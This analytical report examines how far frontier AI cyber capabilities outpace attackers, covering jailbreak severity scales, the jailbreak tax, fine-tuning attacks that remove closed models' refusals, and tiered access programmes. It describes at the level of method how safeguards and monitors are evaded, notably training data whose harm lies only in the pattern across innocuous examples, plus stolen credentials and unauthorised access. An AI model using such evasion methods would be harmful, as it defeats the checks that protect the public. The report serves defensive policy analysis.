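Anthropic tested other models on the same work and concluded that the jailbreak had added nothing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and other weaker models found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Kimi K2.7 matters most for the lag because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, publishes the weights of its K2 models. Attackers could therefore already download this capability.

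Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, since its newest product was off sale and it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also didn't say in its post how it prompted the other models or how much code it gave them. Finding a flaw in a short piece of suspicious code is much easier than finding it in a large program, so if the testers pointed the weaker models to the right place, the comparison would overstate those models' ability and understate Fable's contribution.

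The best independent account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and is quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. She said she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused their first request but agreed to an ordinary programming one. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thinks this should never have led to export controls.

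Her description addresses part of the worry about Anthropic's tests. The flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers, so the experiment could show only that a safeguard had failed, not that Fable could discover a serious unknown flaw in real software.

More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, The Decoder reports. They argued that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws, and that the order deprived defenders of the best tools. Moussouris also signed the letter, so it isn't fully independent of her account. It is weaker evidence about this jailbreak than her account because the other signatories apparently hadn't read Amazon's paper.

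Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* overstates it by crediting CAISI with verifying how often the new classifier works, which Anthropic didn't claim.

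Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. In exchange, it wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had found the model too restrictive even before the change.

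The classifier probably does little to stop an attacker from getting this particular help, and it gives programmers more false alarms. When it blocks a request, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier may still be useful as a precaution if a variation on Amazon's technique would have unlocked something worse.

### How the industry scores jailbreaks

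The dispute was hard to settle partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, written with partners in Project Glasswing. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

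The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a very similar scale in November. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that developers are to use it to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Both scales use the same four criteria under slightly different names. The Forum scores each from zero to three:

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About the ability of a model without safeguards |
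| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores make up the jailbreak's severity and the last two its likelihood. The Forum adds them together to get a rating from low to critical. It was taking comments on the scale until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware.

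Capability gain has special weight in both systems. In Anthropic's draft, a score of zero on this criterion ends the scoring and makes the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the score. Anthropic also lowers the capability gain score if the model produces many useless answers along with the good ones, because an attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart.

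Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum that reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to repair the weakness.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score CJS-0, the level for informative findings. Anthropic had therefore proposed a scale that would give a very low score to the jailbreak that had just led the government to force its model off sale. That doesn't make the scale wrong, since attackers care about capability gain. But the newsletter Resilient Cyber reasonably doubts that developers should control the scale used to judge their own products. It recommends giving the work to an independent body and favours a project at the security organisation OWASP, though the newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.

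According to the same newsletter, a severity score leaves out context. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. Context matters less when attackers have their own API accounts, because they can connect the model to whatever tools they like.

Anthropic's definition of a large gain is a more important problem for the lag. Anthropic gives its highest score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. A jailbreak that turned thousands of novices into mediocre hackers might score lower, even though it gave far more people a capability they lacked.

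### One jailbreak at three dates

Suppose a criminal group finds a jailbreak in March that gives it the full cyber ability of a new frontier model. It works both for finding vulnerabilities and for writing malware, but finding it was very expensive and an expert has to guide the model. In April somebody posts it online with software that a novice can run. In September a company publishes an open-weight model that can do the same work. On the Forum's scale, the scores would be:

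| Criterion | March | April | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 9, but with no capability gain |

The April jailbreak has the highest possible score. By September it no longer counts as serious, despite a total of nine, because an attacker can get the same ability by downloading a model.

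However, the total is a poor guide to the effective lag. The criminal group already has the jailbreak in March, so its effective lag ends that month, even if other people would find the jailbreak hard to discover or use. A novice's effective lag ends in April. A developer needs one score for all attackers to decide what to fix first, but estimating the lag requires considering what each kind of attacker gains.

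Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of Java software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have given an attacker an extraordinary advantage, but finding it today gives him none because every security scanner detects it.

The baseline can change for two different reasons, though. With Log4Shell, defenders learned about the flaw and could repair their software, so finding it became less useful. In the September example, defenders may have repaired nothing, and attackers have another tool. The jailbreak's score falls to zero in both cases, but in the second, everyone who can run the open-weight model now has the dangerous capability.

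Weak safeguards at one company can also lower the scores given to jailbreaks of another company's models. If attackers can easily jailbreak a rival model of equal ability, a new jailbreak of the better-defended model adds little to what they can already do. Each developer could then truthfully report a small capability gain while the industry as a whole was giving attackers a great deal of help.

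### Do jailbroken models give worse answers?

Jailbreaking a model can make it less competent. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) called this loss the jailbreak tax in a paper of the same name. Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so they made models refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, where they knew the right answers. They tried eight jailbreaks. All of them got past the refusals on mathematics, but in the worst case the model's accuracy fell by 92%.

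This is plausible because distorting a request enough to get it past a filter may also make it harder for the model to interpret. The same effect may explain why few of the prompts from Anthropic's bug bounty got harmful answers even from a model without safety training.

Some jailbreaks make a model much less accurate, but this gives little protection against a careful attacker, who will keep the ones that do the least damage. AISI's experts apparently found some of these, since their jailbreaks reduced the models' accuracy only slightly. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to hinder mainly attackers who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, particularly novices.

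A small loss of accuracy matters more in long tasks than in single answers, because errors accumulate. Suppose a network attack takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 60% of its attempts. If a jailbreak reduces its accuracy on each step to 97%, it will succeed in only about 22%. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so the true loss would usually be smaller.

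AISI's tests in 2026 addressed parts of this question. Its April jailbreak of GPT-5.5 kept working when the model acted over many steps, which is evidence more about whether the model complies than about how skilled it is. Its December test of GPT-6.2 Astra measured skill, but on a version without cyber guardrails, so the result is best read as an upper limit on what a jailbreak of the public model could give an attacker.

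How close an attacker gets to that limit depends on whether his jailbreak works at every step. Even a jailbreak that meets FAR.AI's 75% threshold for being universal could leave several steps of a long attack blocked. An attacker can reword a blocked request and try again, but each attempt gives the provider another chance to notice him.

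## Does fine-tuning access remove a closed model's safeguards?

An attacker who can fine-tune a model might have to weaken its refusals only once, whereas a jailbreak may need to work at every step of a long attack. Researchers have weakened the refusals of closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through fine-tuning services that any business could buy. By December 2026, however, these services gave the public little access to flagship models, and OpenAI was closing its service.

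### From uploaded examples to a private model

Suppose an insurer wants a model that answers customers' letters in the company's style. With OpenAI's service, which OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes, the work goes roughly like this:

1. **Upload.** The insurer collects letters with good replies and uploads them. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and suggests starting with 50.
2. **Data screening.** The provider can run the examples through a moderation filter and reject harmful ones.
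3. **Training.** The service adjusts the model until its replies resemble the examples, which OpenAI says may take minutes or hours.
4. **Safety test.** OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories of harm. If too many answers in a category fail, it blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category was the problem.
5. **Private deployment.** The insurer receives an identifier for its new model and puts it in its API requests. The weights stay on OpenAI's servers.
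6. **Monitoring.** The provider can watch the requests and answers, as it can with any API customer.

Google's fine-tuning service leaves the original model unchanged, so one customer's training doesn't affect the model other customers use. Google Cloud explains that training produces a relatively small set of extra parameters, which the service combines with the original model when the customer uses the tuned version.

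Both companies have also offered reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model tries several answers and learns from the scores they receive. This is more useful for difficult reasoning than copying examples, but the customer decides how to score the answers, and therefore what the model learns to produce. The provider has to judge whether the scoring is benign.

The categories in OpenAI's safety test include hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts, but none is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks. The category for illegal acts could cover both, though a model might pass it with a good overall score and still answer the few questions that governments worry about most.

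### Why more training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning changes a model that has already had refusal training. The insurer's examples all show the model answering, so fine-tuning on them rewards answers and never refusals, unless the provider mixes in examples of its own.

A little calculus shows when this does damage. Let *L*ₙ be the model's error on the customer's new examples and *L*ᵣ its error at refusing what it should refuse. A training step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces *L*ₙ fastest, which is −∇*L*ₙ, by a small step size η. The resulting change in the refusal error is approximately:

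Δ*L*ᵣ ≈ −η (∇*L*ᵣ · ∇*L*ₙ)

Learning a new task also improves refusals if the gradients for the task and for refusal point in similar directions. If they point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the refusal error rises. A business that only wants a more obliging assistant can easily weaken its refusals this way, because training a model to oblige customers works against training it to refuse criminals.

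Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that training on popular, harmless datasets made models answer harmful requests more often. The effect was smaller than when the researchers deliberately trained the models to misbehave.

In the deliberate attacks, the tuned models gave instructions for bombs and wrote malware although the researchers had not trained them on those tasks. Stanford HAI concludes that the training removed a general restraint and exposed abilities the models already had. This suggests that an attacker who tunes a weak model this way can remove its refusals without making it more capable.

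A jailbreak affects only the conversation it appears in, so the attacker has to send it again each time. A fine-tuned copy of the model behaves differently in every conversation, so the attacker can ask for what he wants in plain words. But a separate classifier can recognise plain requests more easily than disguised ones, and fine-tuning the model doesn't change that classifier.

A provider can block a jailbreak for everyone by updating a filter, but improving the public model does not change a private fine-tuned copy, which keeps what it learned from its own training. The provider has to find that copy and switch it off.

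### The research record

In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM overrode many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI and other providers later improved their moderation. Murphy and colleagues say modern systems blocked some of the earlier attacks, while other attacks removed the safeguards only partly or made the answers worse.

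*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study from FAR.AI, found that after fine-tuning, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic complied fully with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other crimes. The answers were detailed and high-quality, so fine-tuning seems to avoid the loss of accuracy that some jailbreaks cause. The study also found signs that newer models were more vulnerable than older ones. Murphy and colleagues advise companies and governments to treat the release of any tunable model as the release of an "evil twin" with the same abilities and no safeguards.

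That advice is sound for the model that customers can tune, but a company's tunable model may be much weaker than its best one. In November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Amazon Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models. The model it offered was Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's fastest and cheapest, according to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). FAR.AI's result for Anthropic came eight months later, when Anthropic was already selling Claude Sonnet 4, but it was probably about this small model from early 2024.

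Better screening is only a partial answer. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a 2025 AISI study by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, explains the limits of defences that judge each training example, or each answer, by itself. These work when an example is harmful on its own. But a model learns from all its examples together, so the harm can lie in a pattern that no single example reveals. Banks face a similar problem when a customer splits one large cash deposit into many small ones, none of which is large enough to report.

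The researchers tested the argument on OpenAI's service, and their tuned model answered harmful multiple-choice questions. They also built a stronger monitoring system, which caught other fine-tuning attacks but missed theirs. Choosing the right option from a list is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for how large the danger is.

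If Davies and colleagues are right, a stricter filter of the same kind won't help, because the individual examples contain nothing for it to flag. A provider would need to compare examples with one another, review an account's full activity, or study how training has changed the model. OpenAI's final safety test has the advantage of examining the trained model, but it may miss the same patterns if it grades each answer separately.

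All three studies are experiments by researchers, so they show what an attacker could have done through these services, not whether any criminal did. A lack of reported cases would be only weak reassurance, because the records of an attack made of innocent-looking examples and answers would also look harmless.

### What customers could tune in December 2026

These are the strongest models that the main services are known to have opened to customers:

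| Service | Model | Model released | Who could tune it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Invited customers, as of June 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Google Cloud customers |

OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, according to OpenAI. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o and every tuned copy of them.

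OpenAI has also removed the one reasoning model that it let customers tune. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says the method worked only on o4-mini. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI limited the method to verified organisations and charged $100 per hour of training. OpenAI scheduled the tuned models for removal on 23 October 2026.

OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its timetable, so the move is hard to count as a safety measure. The company may have closed the service because customers no longer needed it once ordinary models followed instructions well. Whatever the motive, the closure removes a route that researchers had repeatedly used to defeat the safeguards.

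Customers can still fine-tune some of OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) said that Microsoft would keep training both models for current customers, hundreds of whom were using tuned versions. Microsoft opened reinforcement fine-tuning of the more capable GPT-5 in May 2026, but only by invitation. An attacker would have needed an invitation or control of an invited company's account.

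AWS has retired Claude 3 Haiku, the Anthropic model that customers were known to be able to fine-tune. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, customers in Bedrock's main regions could no longer start fine-tuning it after 10 March 2026. AWS withdrew the model from those regions in September and from the last of the other listed regions on 27 November.

Google, by contrast, made tuning of three smaller Gemini 3 models generally available on 19 October and added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The notes up to 23 November list no tuning for any Gemini 4 model, so it seems customers still could not tune Argon or Carbon, the company's flagships that autumn.

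A year earlier, in December 2025, Google Cloud still let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top model of its generation. Google planned to shut that model down in June 2026. In a forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer who relied on it asked what he was supposed to move to. The replacement turned out to be the Flash models, which are faster and cheaper than Google's best.

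### How far the tunable models trail

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-4.1 was 19 months old and GPT-5 was 15 months old. Both ages are at least twice the longest open-weight lag that AISI measured for cyberattack. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model ten months newer than GPT-4.1. An attacker who wanted help with hacking would probably do better to download GLM-5.2 than to tune GPT-4.1. The old results on OpenAI's own service are therefore weak evidence about frontier capability today, even if the attacks still work easily.

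Gemini 3.8 Flash is a harder case. Google opened it to tuning 79 days after its release, well under AISI's shortest estimate of the lag. It is also strong at programming. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives it 90.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, up from 81.6% for the previous version. These are Google's own figures, and they don't show how the model compares with the best open-weight ones.

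Google's use of the model is better evidence of its capability. CodeMender, Google's tool for finding, confirming and repairing software vulnerabilities, ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash by default even after Google added Carbon as an option. Speed and price may explain the choice, but Google evidently considers the model good enough for real security work. Google Cloud also sells a cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only to approved customers.

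If fine-tuning weakened the ordinary version's refusals, a customer might get some of the same help without approval. The 2025 results don't show that it would, since the three studies predate the model and Google may have strengthened its defences since then. But this is the case where their findings would matter most in December 2026, so a new test of Gemini 3.8 Flash would be more useful than another demonstration on GPT-4.1.

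### Is a tunable closed model close to an open one?

A Stanford HAI brief argued in January 2024 that closed models with fine-tuning access are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". The same small amount of training had broken the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's downloadable Llama-2-Chat, and was equally easy and cheap for both. The brief therefore urged policymakers to worry less about whether a model is open or closed and more about how people use it.

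Fine-tuning access can remove a closed model's refusals. If refusals were the only safeguard, that would remove most of the difference between closed and open-weight models. But a provider that hosts the tuned model can still charge for it, keep records, filter inputs and outputs, and withdraw it.

Price is the weakest barrier to misuse. Anyone can afford twenty cents, and a criminal business can afford even the $100 an hour that OpenAI charged to fine-tune o4-mini. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when its cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume it.

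Records are more useful, but only if somebody recognises the misuse. The provider has the training file, the account that paid for it and, depending on its retention rules, the requests that followed. An open-weight developer has none of these. In November 2026 Google began letting companies that resell Gemini attach an anonymous label for each end user, so that Google can trace a violation to one person without suspending the reseller's whole project. Records help least against the attack AISI's researchers designed, because nothing in it looks wrong.

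A provider can withdraw a closed model, including its fine-tuned copies, but can't withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the removal date for every fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, including any that attackers made without OpenAI ever noticing. Anyone who removed the refusals from a downloaded Llama-2-Chat in 2023 can still run it. But routine retirement is slow, and removing a model after three years doesn't stop an attacker who needs it for only three months.

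Filters could stop an attacker sooner, because a classifier that runs separately from the model keeps working after the model has stopped refusing. Whatever filters the providers used in the 2025 tests did not stop FAR.AI's researchers from getting full answers from closed models. The two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026 is stronger, but fine-tuning could change the internal numbers that its probe measures. A provider that offered fine-tuning would have to check that the probe still worked on each customer's copy, or run the separate classifier on every exchange, which would cost more.

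## Can identity checks and restricted access restore the lag?

Identity checks can keep a dangerous capability from attackers who can't pass as security professionals, including, probably, most novices. They do much less against someone who steals an approved account, buys access through one or works for an approved company. In April 2026 a small group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, when the company had approved only about 50 organisations.

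### One model with several sets of safeguards

Tiered access lets a provider treat identical requests differently depending on who sends them. If a stranger and a hospital's security team both ask for a program that exploits the same flaw, the provider can block the stranger and help the team.

Anthropic chose which organisations got access to Mythos Preview first. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), they were eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In June the company added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The total was then about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model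 Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

OpenAI took applications instead. It launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added tiers later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now calls the programme Daybreak. In November, OpenAI said "thousands" of security professionals took part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Anthropic's figure is for organisations rather than people, so the two figures don't show which programme is larger.

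In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme that had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its other models. By early December the two companies had similar tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis and checking whether suspected flaws are real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
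| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra and GPT-6.2, and access to special cyber models |

In its lowest tier, Defense Access, Anthropic gives customers its strongest model, Mythos 5.2, but blocks the riskier tasks. In OpenAI's lowest tier, Blue, customers get looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra. An impostor in Anthropic's tier therefore reaches a newer model, and what he can do with it depends on how well the filters work.

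Anthropic tested its access tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). Its success rate without safeguards was almost the same, at 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

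For these tasks, a Red Team account helps an attacker about as much as a perfect jailbreak would. Anthropic still blocks some requests in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but relies mainly on vetting and monitoring. The Defense Access result is harder to interpret because all four successes could have come from one of the ten operations, and an attacker who combined a Defense account with a jailbreak might do better.

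OpenAI's tiers also differ sharply. In OpenAI's own test of remote exploits, GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to selected Red customers in November, completed 95% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra refused all of them under Daybreak Blue, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

### What a provider can check

Each check gives the provider a different piece of information, and none of them reveals what the customer intends to do.

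| Check | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The customer can pay | Criminals have money, or other people's cards |
| Location | Where the connection seems to come from | The customer can route traffic through another country |
| Identity document | A named person exists and probably opened the account | The document is stolen or forged, or its owner sells the account |
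| Organisation records | A company exists and does security work | An employee of a real company is dishonest |
| Login security | The approved user is the one signing in | The approved user passes on what he gets |
| Behaviour over time | The customer's use matches the stated purpose | An attack looks like an authorised test |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals seeking Defense Access to have a government photo ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, so the process would delay an attacker who can pass with a false identity by only days.

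Red Team Access is much harder to get by fraud. A small testing firm without public credentials must have been registered as a business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. An attacker who set up a company when a new capability appeared would have to wait at least a year, which is longer than AISI's highest estimate of the open-weight lag, seven months. The attacker could avoid the wait by taking over an older company or getting a job at an approved one. Anthropic requires background checks on users in this tier but relies on each organisation to attest that it has done them.

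OpenAI asks individuals for government ID and runs know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October it has also required a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present. The key makes a stolen password nearly useless, but it doesn't stop an account holder from selling the model's answers.

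The provider can also make mistakes. OpenAI found what it called a technical issue in its verification process, withdrew Blue access from the affected individuals and asked them to reapply. Some of them may never have been eligible for access, which would be more serious than the disruption OpenAI apologised for, but its notice doesn't give the number of accounts or explain what went wrong.

### Stolen, resold and unauthorised access

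Stolen credentials let an attacker skip the identity check. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that a group it calls Storm-2139 had used exposed customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, altered what the service would do, and resold access. The credentials belonged to genuine customers, so checking their identities more carefully wouldn't have helped.

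Shorter-lived credentials can limit the misuse of stolen keys. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic allowed Defense Access customers to use only API keys that expire within seven days. After that date, it allows no API keys. A thief who copied a seven-day key could use it for a week at most, unless they could also steal its replacement.

Resellers get around location restrictions. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but in February 2026 it said commercial proxy services were reselling access there. One network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, so closing one removes very little of its capacity. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers with vetted access to pass it on without permission, which gives the companies grounds to ban a reseller once they find one.

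The Mythos Preview case is the most relevant to the lag because the model was on restricted release. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since the day it was announced, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, which does not confirm that the access occurred.

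Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks. If the report is right, they got access on the day the model was announced, and Anthropic's vetting of the Glasswing partners didn't affect them because they came in through a supplier.

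Leaks also become more likely as a programme grows. If *N* people have access and each has a small, independent chance *q* of leaking it during the lag, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking access. If 200 organisations each admit 25 people, the Specialized Access limit, the chance of a leak within four months is about 15%. If 1,000 organisations each admit 75 people, the Red Team limit, it is about 92%. The leak rate is invented, but the risk rises as more people get access. This is a problem for Anthropic, which expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. However, a leak helps only the people who obtain that access, and only until the provider finds and closes it.

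### Which rules are binding

Developers designed these programmes mostly by choice. The main American and European rules affect them in different ways:

| Rule | Does it bind developers? | What it means for access |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Not directly, since it directs federal agencies | Sets up a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
| US export controls | Yes, with criminal and civil penalties | The government can require a licence before foreigners use a model |
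| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but signing it is a way to show compliance with the Act | Lists limiting API access to vetted users as a possible safeguard |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents |
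| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Imposes similar duties on large developers |

CyberScoop describes the executive order as scaled back. Anthropic's promise at the end of June to give the government early access to models was voluntary, and the company itself called for binding rules applying equally to all frontier developers.

Export controls are the strongest of these tools, as the suspension of Fable 5 in June showed. But they depend on nationality, which most access checks don't establish. Anthropic accepts a driving licence as proof of identity, and a licence usually doesn't show citizenship. If the government imposed a similar order, Anthropic would have to collect more information from many customers it had already verified.

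The state laws do not cover every breach of restricted access. California treats unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. The Mythos Preview group reportedly used the model without taking its weights or harming anyone, so a company would probably not have to report a similar case. Defenders counting on several months' warning might then never learn that unauthorised users already had the capability.

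### The case against restriction

Restrictions can slow down defenders more than attackers. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Their complaint is strongest once an open-weight model can do the same work. Before then, removing the limits would also give attackers a better tool than they could download. Defenders also have to wait for access. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications in two weeks, but in early December high demand was making reviews take longer.

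Access is also unequal. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A well-connected bank can lobby more easily than a rural hospital. Individuals can't apply for either company's offensive testing tier, however skilled they are, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the inequality through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that hospitals and utilities also need staff who can supervise a new tool and fit it into old systems without disrupting services. The paper supports managed access but criticises how developers and governments use the time it provides.

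Gatekeepers also gain power over the rest of the industry. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion. According to its *Cyber Verification Program* page as of October, Anthropic considers whether a foreign government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and takes more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible concerns, but an applicant may be unable to change the facts behind a refusal. Anthropic also reviews every new Specialized Access applicant with the US government, so a European grid operator may need Washington's approval to test its own systems with Claude.

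Restricting access also makes a developer's claims harder to check. Anthropic both assessed how dangerous Mythos was and decided who could examine it. Ee and Kraprayoon note that outsiders struggled to judge whether the model was as significant as the company said.

Identity checks and restricted access also reduce researchers' privacy. An independent researcher has to hand over identity documents and, in most cases, let Anthropic retain their conversations. Those conversations may describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet, which would make them valuable to a thief. Anthropic exempts some organisations from this retention, which protects their secrets but makes it harder for the company to notice an impostor.

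### What the head start has bought

Supporters of restriction reply that a head start lets defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, and reviewers have rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some members, who classified their findings differently. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

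These are counts of flaws found, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone patches it and users install the patch. Anthropic said in June that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Finding more flaws may not help if a software maker can't repair the ones it already knows about. For example, a company that learns of 1,000 flaws and can repair 20 a week will fix about 340 in four months. Discovering another 1,000 wouldn't change that number, although it might help the company choose the worst ones to fix first. Another month's head start would allow almost 90 more repairs, and doubling the repair team's output would allow about 340 more.

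Defenders have completed some repairs. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how Poland's national cyber response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik network routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. Six is a small number, and attackers had found at least some of the flaws without waiting for an open-weight model. But the defenders did use the model to produce a working repair, which a head start is meant to allow.

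Since August, Anthropic's code-scanning product has also given business customers patches suggested by Mythos, without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because users receive only specific outputs. That seems right for requests to write an exploit. But a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the arrangement is safe only if customers scan their own code.

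## Who has misused closed models, and what harm followed?

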